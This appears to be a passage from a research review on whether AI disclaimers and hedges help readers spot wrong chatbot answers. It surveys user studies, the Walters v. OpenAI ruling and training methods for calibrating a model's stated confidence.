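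The evidence for the disclaimer is not strong. A difference in ARR this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks. There were only two logic questions. Neither part of the improvement was clearly significant on its own, and participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between versions. Overall, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. If participants had always made the right choice between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62.1%.

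### The same disclaimer on another task

In the jar task, people could move part of the way towards the advice. Bo and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advised number} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The researchers calculated the reliance measures three times, with a stricter definition of following the advice each time. Each cell lists RLR, RSR and ARR in that order.

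| Version | Any movement towards the advice | More than halfway | Nearly all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.91 / 0.15 / 1.07 | 0.80 / 0.39 / 1.32 | 0.47 / 0.68 / 1.45 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 0.91 / 0.22 / 1.17 | 0.74 / 0.47 / 1.38 | 0.39 / 0.79 / 1.91 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.93 / 0.23 / 1.20 | 0.80 / 0.42 / 1.37 | 0.30 / 0.77 / 1.34 |
| Implicit answer | 0.67 / 0.43 / 1.18 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 1.01 | 0.34 / 0.67 / 1.03 |

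No version improved ARR significantly under any definition. Even the rise from 1.45 to 1.91 with the disclaimer could easily be due to chance. On this task, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight on average, but it did not clearly make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Participants also rated their confidence in their answers before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Only the disclaimer helped with this. Among people who saw it and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was bad than when it was good. With highlighting, confidence rose significantly more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

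### How a generic disclaimer can help

A disclaimer that appears on every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, but it may still help readers tell good advice from bad if it makes them compare the advice with what they already know. They may then find an error that the warning doesn't identify. The result on the logic questions is therefore a reason not to dismiss warnings just because they are generic.

This would also explain why the disclaimer helped on only one task. A suspicious reader can find the flaw in an argument about a logic question because everything needed to test it is on the page, but has little to test advice about a jar of jellybeans against. Bo and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that the advice about the jars was longer and more complex. The disclaimer also added little time, which fits poorly with the idea that it made people think harder. People took much longer with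 the implicit answer and did not do better. The disclaimer might have changed how people read without slowing them down, but the experiment can't show this.

The benefit may also fade. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, while a regular chatbot user may see a disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. They also note that answering a question alone first makes people engage with it, whereas many users go straight to the chatbot. Their disclaimer came at the end of the advice and included a request for the reader to act, so the result may not apply to a one-line disclaimer under a text box. But they cite classroom research in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from a language model.

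### Highlighted words are not hedged claims

Uncertainty highlighting, which marks some parts of an answer and not others, did worse than the disclaimer on the logic questions. This result is weak evidence about claim-specific hedges, although highlighting may resemble them.

The highlighting showed how predictable each word was. Bo and colleagues shaded words pink when the model gave them a probability below about 61%, and red below about 37%. Word probabilities reflect phrasing as well as facts, so the shading can mark true sentences and miss false ones. The researchers reminded participants in the survey what the colours meant but didn't tell them that the colours came from word probabilities. They had also manipulated some recommendations to make them wrong, so the probabilities may not have reflected how likely GPT-4o was to give that advice on its own. They acknowledge that it is better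 to highlight words based on how likely someone is to need to edit them.

A hedge such as "probably in 1590" is much easier to interpret. It applies to a claim, and readers know roughly what it means.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a different problem with marking uncertain words. They split 192 participants into four groups and showed them all the same GPT-4o mini answers to eight medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The others saw a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

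| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| One figure for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so participants trusted the AI more but were no better at telling when it was right. None of the displays improved accuracy.

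Showing people uncertainty figures for each step made them check less. They clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that the display let people judge reliability without outside sources, but those people's answers were no more accurate. Some of them may have taken the detailed display as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

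The uncertainty figures may also have been unreliable. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with accurate figures, because they wanted to show people what current methods produce. The results are therefore a reason for caution about those methods, but they don't show how people would respond to uncertainty figures that reliably marked the errors.

### Hedging a whole answer

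Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, four right and four wrong.

One group saw AI answers, half of which began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw the same proportion of hedges, but in an impersonal form such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A third group saw AI answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Participants who saw AI answers rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 5 and, at the end, rated their willingness to use the system on the same scale.

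| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in AI answers | Willingness to use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

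Since the questions had only two possible answers and the AI was right on half of them, the averages also imply how often people accepted wrong answers. If *A* is the share of right AI answers that people accepted and *B* the share of wrong ones, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{A + (1-B)}{2}, \qquad B = \text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} + 0.5$$

People who saw no hedges accepted about 67% of the wrong answers, while those who saw first-person hedges accepted about 52%. Both groups accepted about 95% or more of the right answers. These figures are rough because they are calculated from published averages that come from a statistical model. They are consistent with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the hedges reduced over-reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

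The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges gave no more information about which answers were wrong than a generic disclaimer does. People still became better at rejecting wrong answers, and much of the benefit probably came from checking answers themselves. In the group with first-person hedges, participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

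Those participants were also about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), well above the 63.9% accuracy of people who saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful throughout. The estimates are imprecise, but a hedge may affect how readers judge claims other than the one it marks.

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, so a company might have a commercial reason to avoid them even if they help users. Another reason to avoid hedges is that the people who rate model answers dislike them. Microsoft nevertheless includes first-person hedges in its collection of design examples as a way to reduce over-reliance.

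The people without AI answers did best, and took less time than those who saw answers without hedges. The study's design partly explains this, because an AI that is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing. The result also shows how strongly people can rely on such an AI, since participants who saw unhedged answers searched the web themselves for only 19% of their answers, compared with 93% in the group without AI.

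### What a missing hedge conveys

The claims in a typical answer have no hedge. Zhou and colleagues used a game with an imaginary AI called Marvin to test how people interpret this. Each of 25 participants saw 106 questions about little-known capital cities, along with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

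Participants treated plain statements much like statements of certainty. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time whether its reply began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is" or an emphatic one such as "I'm certain it's". When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

This matters for an answer that ends in a generic disclaimer, because the answer still states every claim plainly. In the answer about the obelisk in St Peter's Square, the wrong year would look as certain as the claim that the obelisk is red granite. Zhou and colleagues did not add a disclaimer to Marvin's replies, so it is unknown how much one would have reduced reliance on the plain replies.

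They then ran 50 rounds with full answers and feedback, using 25 new participants for each of three versions. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so a participant who always relied on Marvin would score zero.

In the first version, Marvin always used emphatic phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. Participants made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

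The other two versions contained five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds, followed by 30 rounds with perfectly matched wording. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Misleading answers | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with emphatic wording | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

Participants recovered completely from unnecessary hedges but not from confident errors. After seeing emphatic answers turn out wrong, they relied slightly more often on hedged answers (9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first experiment), although every hedged answer in this version was wrong. Confident errors therefore seemed to make participants less likely to heed accurate hedges.

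The game exaggerates how useful hedges can be. Its first version is close to the best possible case, because hedges appeared on every wrong answer and no others. In contrast, the five real models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about a quarter of their wrong answers, and the older models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely expressed certainty or doubt unless asked to. The questions also gave participants almost nothing to judge by except the wording. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which may have raised the scores. The game does show that people can use well-placed hedges very effectively and learn quickly from feedback, which users of real chatbots often don't get.

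### Explanations that sound convincing

Most chatbot answers include an explanation, which can also affect how sure readers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in answers with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence.

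| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Most of the models' useful information about which answers were wrong did not reach the readers. Readers' confidence also had a higher expected calibration error than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

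Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 only 50%. Readers couldn't have known the set was so difficult, and someone used to a more accurate chatbot would guess too high. This doesn't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the average level of confidence.

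A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Confidence was low, medium or high ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). For GPT-3.5, a long explanation had about 115 words and a short one about 34. The third and shortest version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers responded strongly to the expressions of confidence, as they should. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be chance). Extra detail can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing without helping readers judge whether it is right. This effect works against a disclaimer at the end of a long answer.

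Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though still not as good as the models' own.

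Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement but not their choice of answers, because they rarely knew enough to find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. For such readers, a hedge is useful only if they can look up the answer or ask someone who knows.

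### Disclaimers as a sign of honesty

A disclaimer might also make people trust an answer more. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that AI disclaimers can "create overconfidence" because some people read them as a sign of honesty. The study is small and exploratory, with 52 respondents, most of them young and highly educated. They rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI, giving 378 sets of ratings in total. The paragraphs had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in ordinary or bold text, or a banner at the top.

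Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 for not at all to 5 for very strongly:

| Disclaimer | Average influence rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Ordinary text at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold text at the end | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The first row also casts doubt on the whole scale, because people reported moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. Some may have been thinking of a disclaimer on an earlier paragraph, or chosen the middle of the scale because the question made no sense. Either way, a rating of about 3 isn't evidence that a disclaimer influenced anyone.

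Todkar also suggests that people overlook familiar banners, since the banner on AI paragraphs had the lowest influence rating, 3.11. But AI paragraphs with no disclaimer had practically the same rating, 3.12, and the study did not measure whether anyone looked at the banner.

The idea that a disclaimer can signal honesty comes from written comments. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Some people clearly react this way, but a comment like this doesn't show that the disclaimer raised trust, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. A direct test would compare trust in the same paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, but the reported trust ratings are broken down by subject and persuasive wording, not by disclaimer.

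A rise in trust would be overconfidence only if people trusted the paragraphs more than they deserved. The average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5, but the study did not vary whether the paragraphs were true or compare the ratings with the paragraphs' accuracy, so that level of trust may have been reasonable. The disclaimers on financial and medical paragraphs also said only that the information was not professional advice, without warning that it might contain errors.

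### One false statement in court

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia state court decided in May 2025, concerned a false statement that one reader saw. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT told Riehl that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI.

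The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact. It considered the warnings in ChatGPT's interface and terms of use that answers could be wrong, along with the rest of the context. The same conversation had also included replies that ChatGPT could not open the link to the lawsuit and that the suit was more recent than its training data. Riehl had seen false answers from ChatGPT before, had access to the real documents, and soon established that the accusation was untrue.

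The ruling therefore doesn't show that a generic disclaimer would have been enough on its own. The statement that ChatGPT could not open the link was much more specific and gave Riehl a reason to doubt anything ChatGPT then said about that document. The court's decision also rested on separate grounds, because Walters had not shown the fault by OpenAI that the law requires and could not recover damages.

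OpenAI's legal responsibility is also a separate question from whether warnings stop people believing false statements. The court applied a legal standard to a case in which a journalist could check the accusation and did. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could also check the answers, but those who saw no hedges still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones.

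## Ways to attach uncertainty to the claim it concerns

Language models often have more information about which of their answers are wrong than their wording conveys. Training can get them to express some of that information as a hedge, a percentage or a less specific answer. But most of the evidence comes from small models and short factual questions. Several methods also measure only how consistently a model answers, so they miss any error it makes every time.

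### Information the wording leaves out

A model can hedge the right claim only if its internal state differs between answers it is likely to get right and those it is likely to get wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such a difference in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations after it read a question but before it began answering, and had it answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this success rate.

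In Qwen2.5, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the percentage the model stated when asked how sure it was of solving the problem. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

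Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. It stayed below 0.04 between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe in every layer of Qwen2.5. The model seems to represent its chance of being right largely separately from the confidence it will state.

Near-right angles are limited evidence that the two signals are separate, because almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give related readings if the activations vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. But when they defined the directions by subtracting average activations instead of fitting probes, the similarity reached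 0.26 in one layer, so the two signals probably overlap a little.

The overlap disappeared when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. The similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the reasoning itself is an unlikely cause.

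To correct the stated percentage, they calculated a steering vector **v**. It is the average difference in activations between prompts that led the model to state more than 75% and prompts that led it to state less than 25% on the same question. Adding the vector to the activations **h** while the model writes its rating changes the percentage:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

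On mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with a steering strength (α) of −0.75, and 99% with an α of 0.75. Using one α for every question would shift all the ratings together, so the researchers choose α separately for each. If the probe predicts a 30% success rate on a problem where the stated confidence would otherwise be 80%, they use the α that brought the average rating down to 30% on a separate set of problems.

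| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These results cover only MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Each question's rating is an average of 50 ratings, while a user would normally see only one. The rating also concerns the chance of solving the problem, not whether the particular answer the user sees is right.

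*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. Probes on its activations reached between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on where in the model the activations came from.

Newer models may have less hidden information about their confidence to recover. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave useful confidence percentages when asked, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 on 99 trivia questions. These figures are imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors. For such models, the harder problem may be getting this confidence information into ordinary answers.

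### Components that raise confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* traced inflated confidence to particular parts of two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and measured how the model's internal preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They selected the cases where this preference fell sharply and looked for the components responsible.

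About ten components, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced much of the preference for high numbers on the wrong answers studied, and largely the same components appeared on different question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed between 74% and 79% of that preference.

In a control experiment on the Qwen model, replacing the wrong answer with another wrong answer of the same kind lowered the preference by 7.7 points on the researchers' scale, almost as much as the 8.5 points from replacing it with the correct answer. The components therefore respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, rather than whether it is true. This fits the extra confidence other researchers found when an answer appeared as the model's own.

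Subtracting a fixed steering vector from these components improved calibration on all three question sets. The table compares this with Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a probability.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE with best steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
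| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better than steering in all four comparisons and needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers don't claim that steering beats it. They reasonably present the steering results as further evidence that these components cause the inflated ratings. It's unclear whether steering also works as a repair, because the study doesn't report AUROC. Steering may lower confidence everywhere without making wrong answers easier to find.

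### Asking for hedges

The simplest method is to instruct the model to hedge when it is unsure. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. They scored the confidence expressed in each answer's wording with a small model they had trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences.

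The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more than GPT-5. Claude's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's ECE stayed at 0.47, and its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence, so part of Claude's improvement may come from declining more questions rather than hedging its answers better.

Few users will write such an instruction, so Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without one. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, sorted the questions into five levels by how much the answers varied, and trained the model on sentences that expressed a matching degree of doubt. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA it reached only 0.58, and ECE remained very high at 0.76.

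### Hedges built from repeated answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning works on a similar principle but checks each sampled answer against the others. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build the training data in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. For each claim, find the share of the model's other sampled answers that do not contradict it.
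4. Choose a hedge that people associate with that share.
5. Put the hedged claims back together as a new answer.

Suppose the question is when Fontana moved the obelisk, and the model answers ten times. (The numbers are invented, but the hedges come from the study.)

| Year given | Answers | Other nine answers that agree | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | 6 | 5 (56%) | "likely" |
| 1590 | 3 | 2 (22%) | "unlikely" |
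| 1585 | 1 | 0 (0%) | "impossible" |

All ten rewritten answers go into the training data, so 1586 still appears in six of them. The model should learn to hedge without changing how often it gives each year.

Eikema and colleagues score the result by comparing a claim's decisiveness *D*, how sure the wording sounds, with the model's confidence *C*, the share from step 3. For an answer containing *n* claims, the score is

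$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lvert D_j - C_j \rvert$$

They average this score within bands of similar confidence and then across the bands. The final figure is 1 if wording matches confidence perfectly and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. The table gives results on PopQA, a difficult set of short factual questions.

| Model | Before training | Told to hedge | Trained, hedge within the sentence | Trained, hedge added at the end |
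|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to two other question sets. Accuracy fell slightly, for example from 23.6% to 21.9% for the largest model on PopQA.

The trained answers can read strangely. On PopQA, the largest model called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. Asked who directed a film, a model replied that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. "I don't know" would be more useful to someone who asked for a name. The accuracy figures also count an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, even in a sentence that calls the answer impossible.

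A more fundamental weakness is that the hedge, like any confidence figure from repeated sampling, marks an error as certain if the model makes it every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* drew three extra answers to each trivia question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong, and they treat correctness as a matter for earlier training. That division is coherent, but a user would have no way to tell whether an answer that a faithful model calls certain is also correct.

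### Less specific answers

A model can make a less precise claim instead of hedging a precise one. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers vary on the day and month of Einstein's birth but always give the year as 1879. In that case, the best answer is just the year. OpenAI's advice to use round numbers or ranges for uncertain figures follows the same idea.

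Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about where and when famous people were born and died. They trained the model to give the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 supported, and to say "I don't know" if there was none. Doubling the earlier obelisk samples in the same proportions would give twelve answers of 1586, six of 1590 and two of 1585. Only 14 fall in the 1580s, but all 20 fall in the same century, so the trained model would answer "in the sixteenth century", which is true but much less informative than "likely 1586".

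Accuracy alone would reward a model for answering every question with a century, so Ellinger and Groh score usefulness as well. A wrong answer gets −1 and "I don't know" gets 0. A correct date that narrows the time to *w* years gets

$$G(w) = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

This gives 1 for the exact day, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. A model that is certain of the year can earn 0.54 by giving only the year. If it gives the exact day, with a chance *p* of being right, it earns 2*p* − 1 on average. It should therefore give the day only if *p* is above 77%. A heavier penalty for errors would raise this threshold.

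The table gives average usefulness scores. The "fixed limit" applies one rule to all of the untrained model's answers, such as never giving a date more specific than the year. Ellinger and Groh chose the best limit for each model after seeing the test results, so the fixed limit is a strong baseline.

| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: fixed limit | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: fixed limit | Places: trained |
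|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Many of the precise answers that were wrong contained a correct but vaguer answer. Limiting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. For the three smaller models, training did at least as well as the best fixed limit on precision, and usually better. On both kinds of question, Gemma, the largest model, did worse with training than with the fixed limit.

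On three other question sets, all four models became vaguer more often where the untrained model had been less confident, so they had learned more than to be vague about everything. Gemma again gained little. On one of these sets, graders preferred Gemma's answer from before training in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of them, Gemma had admitted ignorance before training and gave a wrong answer afterward. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 80% agreement may have encouraged Gemma to answer even when its samples disagreed, but they did not retrain it with a stricter rule.

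### Training a model to state a percentage

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in a single answer a confidence level that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. Cacioli specified the method and the criterion for success in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This requires an answer key, unlike methods that only compare a model's answers with each other.

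The original plan kept a question only if the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target close to 95%. The model learned to be confident about everything. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan called for stopping at that point.

Cacioli then removed the filter, a change the plan had not included, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control, the same targets shuffled among the questions gave 0.501, so the model had learned more than the format. It stated only two levels of confidence:

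| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The model's average confidence is 50% and it is right about 50% of the time, so it shows almost no overconfidence on average. But each of the two confidence levels is still off by about 17 or 18 points. They work better as labels ("check this" and "probably fine") than as probabilities.

Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both versions, and training on wrong answers can't explain the drop in the filtered version. Cacioli can't say whether the better AUROC comes from better self-knowledge or from different answers. The fix was tested on only one model, in one training run, so it is promising but needs repeating. The explanation for the original failure is more secure, because a model can hardly learn when to state low confidence from examples that almost never state it.

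*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reaches the same conclusion from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. If a model almost never states low confidence, there are few low-confidence attempts to reward. Before training, the three models in the study stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, so even a reward that penalised overconfidence changed them slowly.

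The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 attempts at each problem and sets the target confidence for an attempt halfway between the problem's success rate *q* and the attempt's own result *z* (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

$$c^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a right attempt gets a confidence target of 60% and a wrong one 10%. The targets average 20% across all attempts, matching the true success rate. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from both right and wrong attempts but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones, which addresses the concern that motivated Cacioli's filter.

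Across 16 sets of mathematical and general questions, adding CalibSFT before reinforcement learning improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With one method, it lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. Without reinforcement learning afterwards, CalibSFT still lowered ECE on general questions, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. CalibSFT seems to make the model able to express low confidence, and reinforcement learning then teaches it which answers call for low confidence.

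### Long answers

All these methods deal mainly with answers that make one claim. Eikema and colleagues skipped the step of splitting answers into claims when building their data, because at least 98% of the answers didn't need it. Long answers need to be split because a single score for the whole text, like a generic disclaimer, doesn't show which claims are uncertain.

Each piece of an answer that gets a confidence score has to be small enough to be true or false on its own. "Fontana moved it to its present position in 1590" makes three claims, about who moved the obelisk, where it went and when. A low score for the whole sentence wouldn't show which claim was doubtful. With separate scores, the year might get 55% and the rest 98%, and the model could hedge only the year.

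*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tried claim-by-claim scoring on short biographies. DeepSeek Flash wrote five separate claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence percentage. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the percentages, and the researchers reviewed every claim it marked as contradicted.

| Result of the check | Claims | Mean confidence |
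|---|---|---|
| Supported | 83 | 91.9% |
| Contradicted | 5 | 83.0% |
| Not enough evidence | 12 | – |

The AUROC was 0.88, so the false claims usually had lower confidence than the true ones, though one of the five false ones had at least 90% confidence. The AUROC could easily have been quite different, because each false claim accounts for a fifth of the comparisons and could move the result by up to 0.2.

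Of the 88 claims the researchers could settle, 94% were true. DeepSeek's mean confidence across the 88 was about 91%, so it was slightly underconfident overall. The researchers present its high confidence in false claims as the main failure, but a well-calibrated model can give 83% confidence to a claim that turns out to be false. Mean confidence differed by only nine points between true and false claims, which makes it hard to use confidence to choose which claims to hedge.

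Checking was also unreliable. Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those judgements. They did not give the same review to the claims it marked as supported, so some errors may remain there. A larger study would need better checking and more false claims.

### What the developers' guides ask for

Under OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a model's wording should match its confidence. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior.

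OpenAI's guide is more specific about form. It recommends conversational hedges over percentages and ranks confident and hedged answers. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, expressing uncertainty was a guideline in the February 2025 version, while not lying was a stronger, user-level rule. Context can override a guideline more easily, so a model might reasonably hedge less when a user asks for a terse answer.

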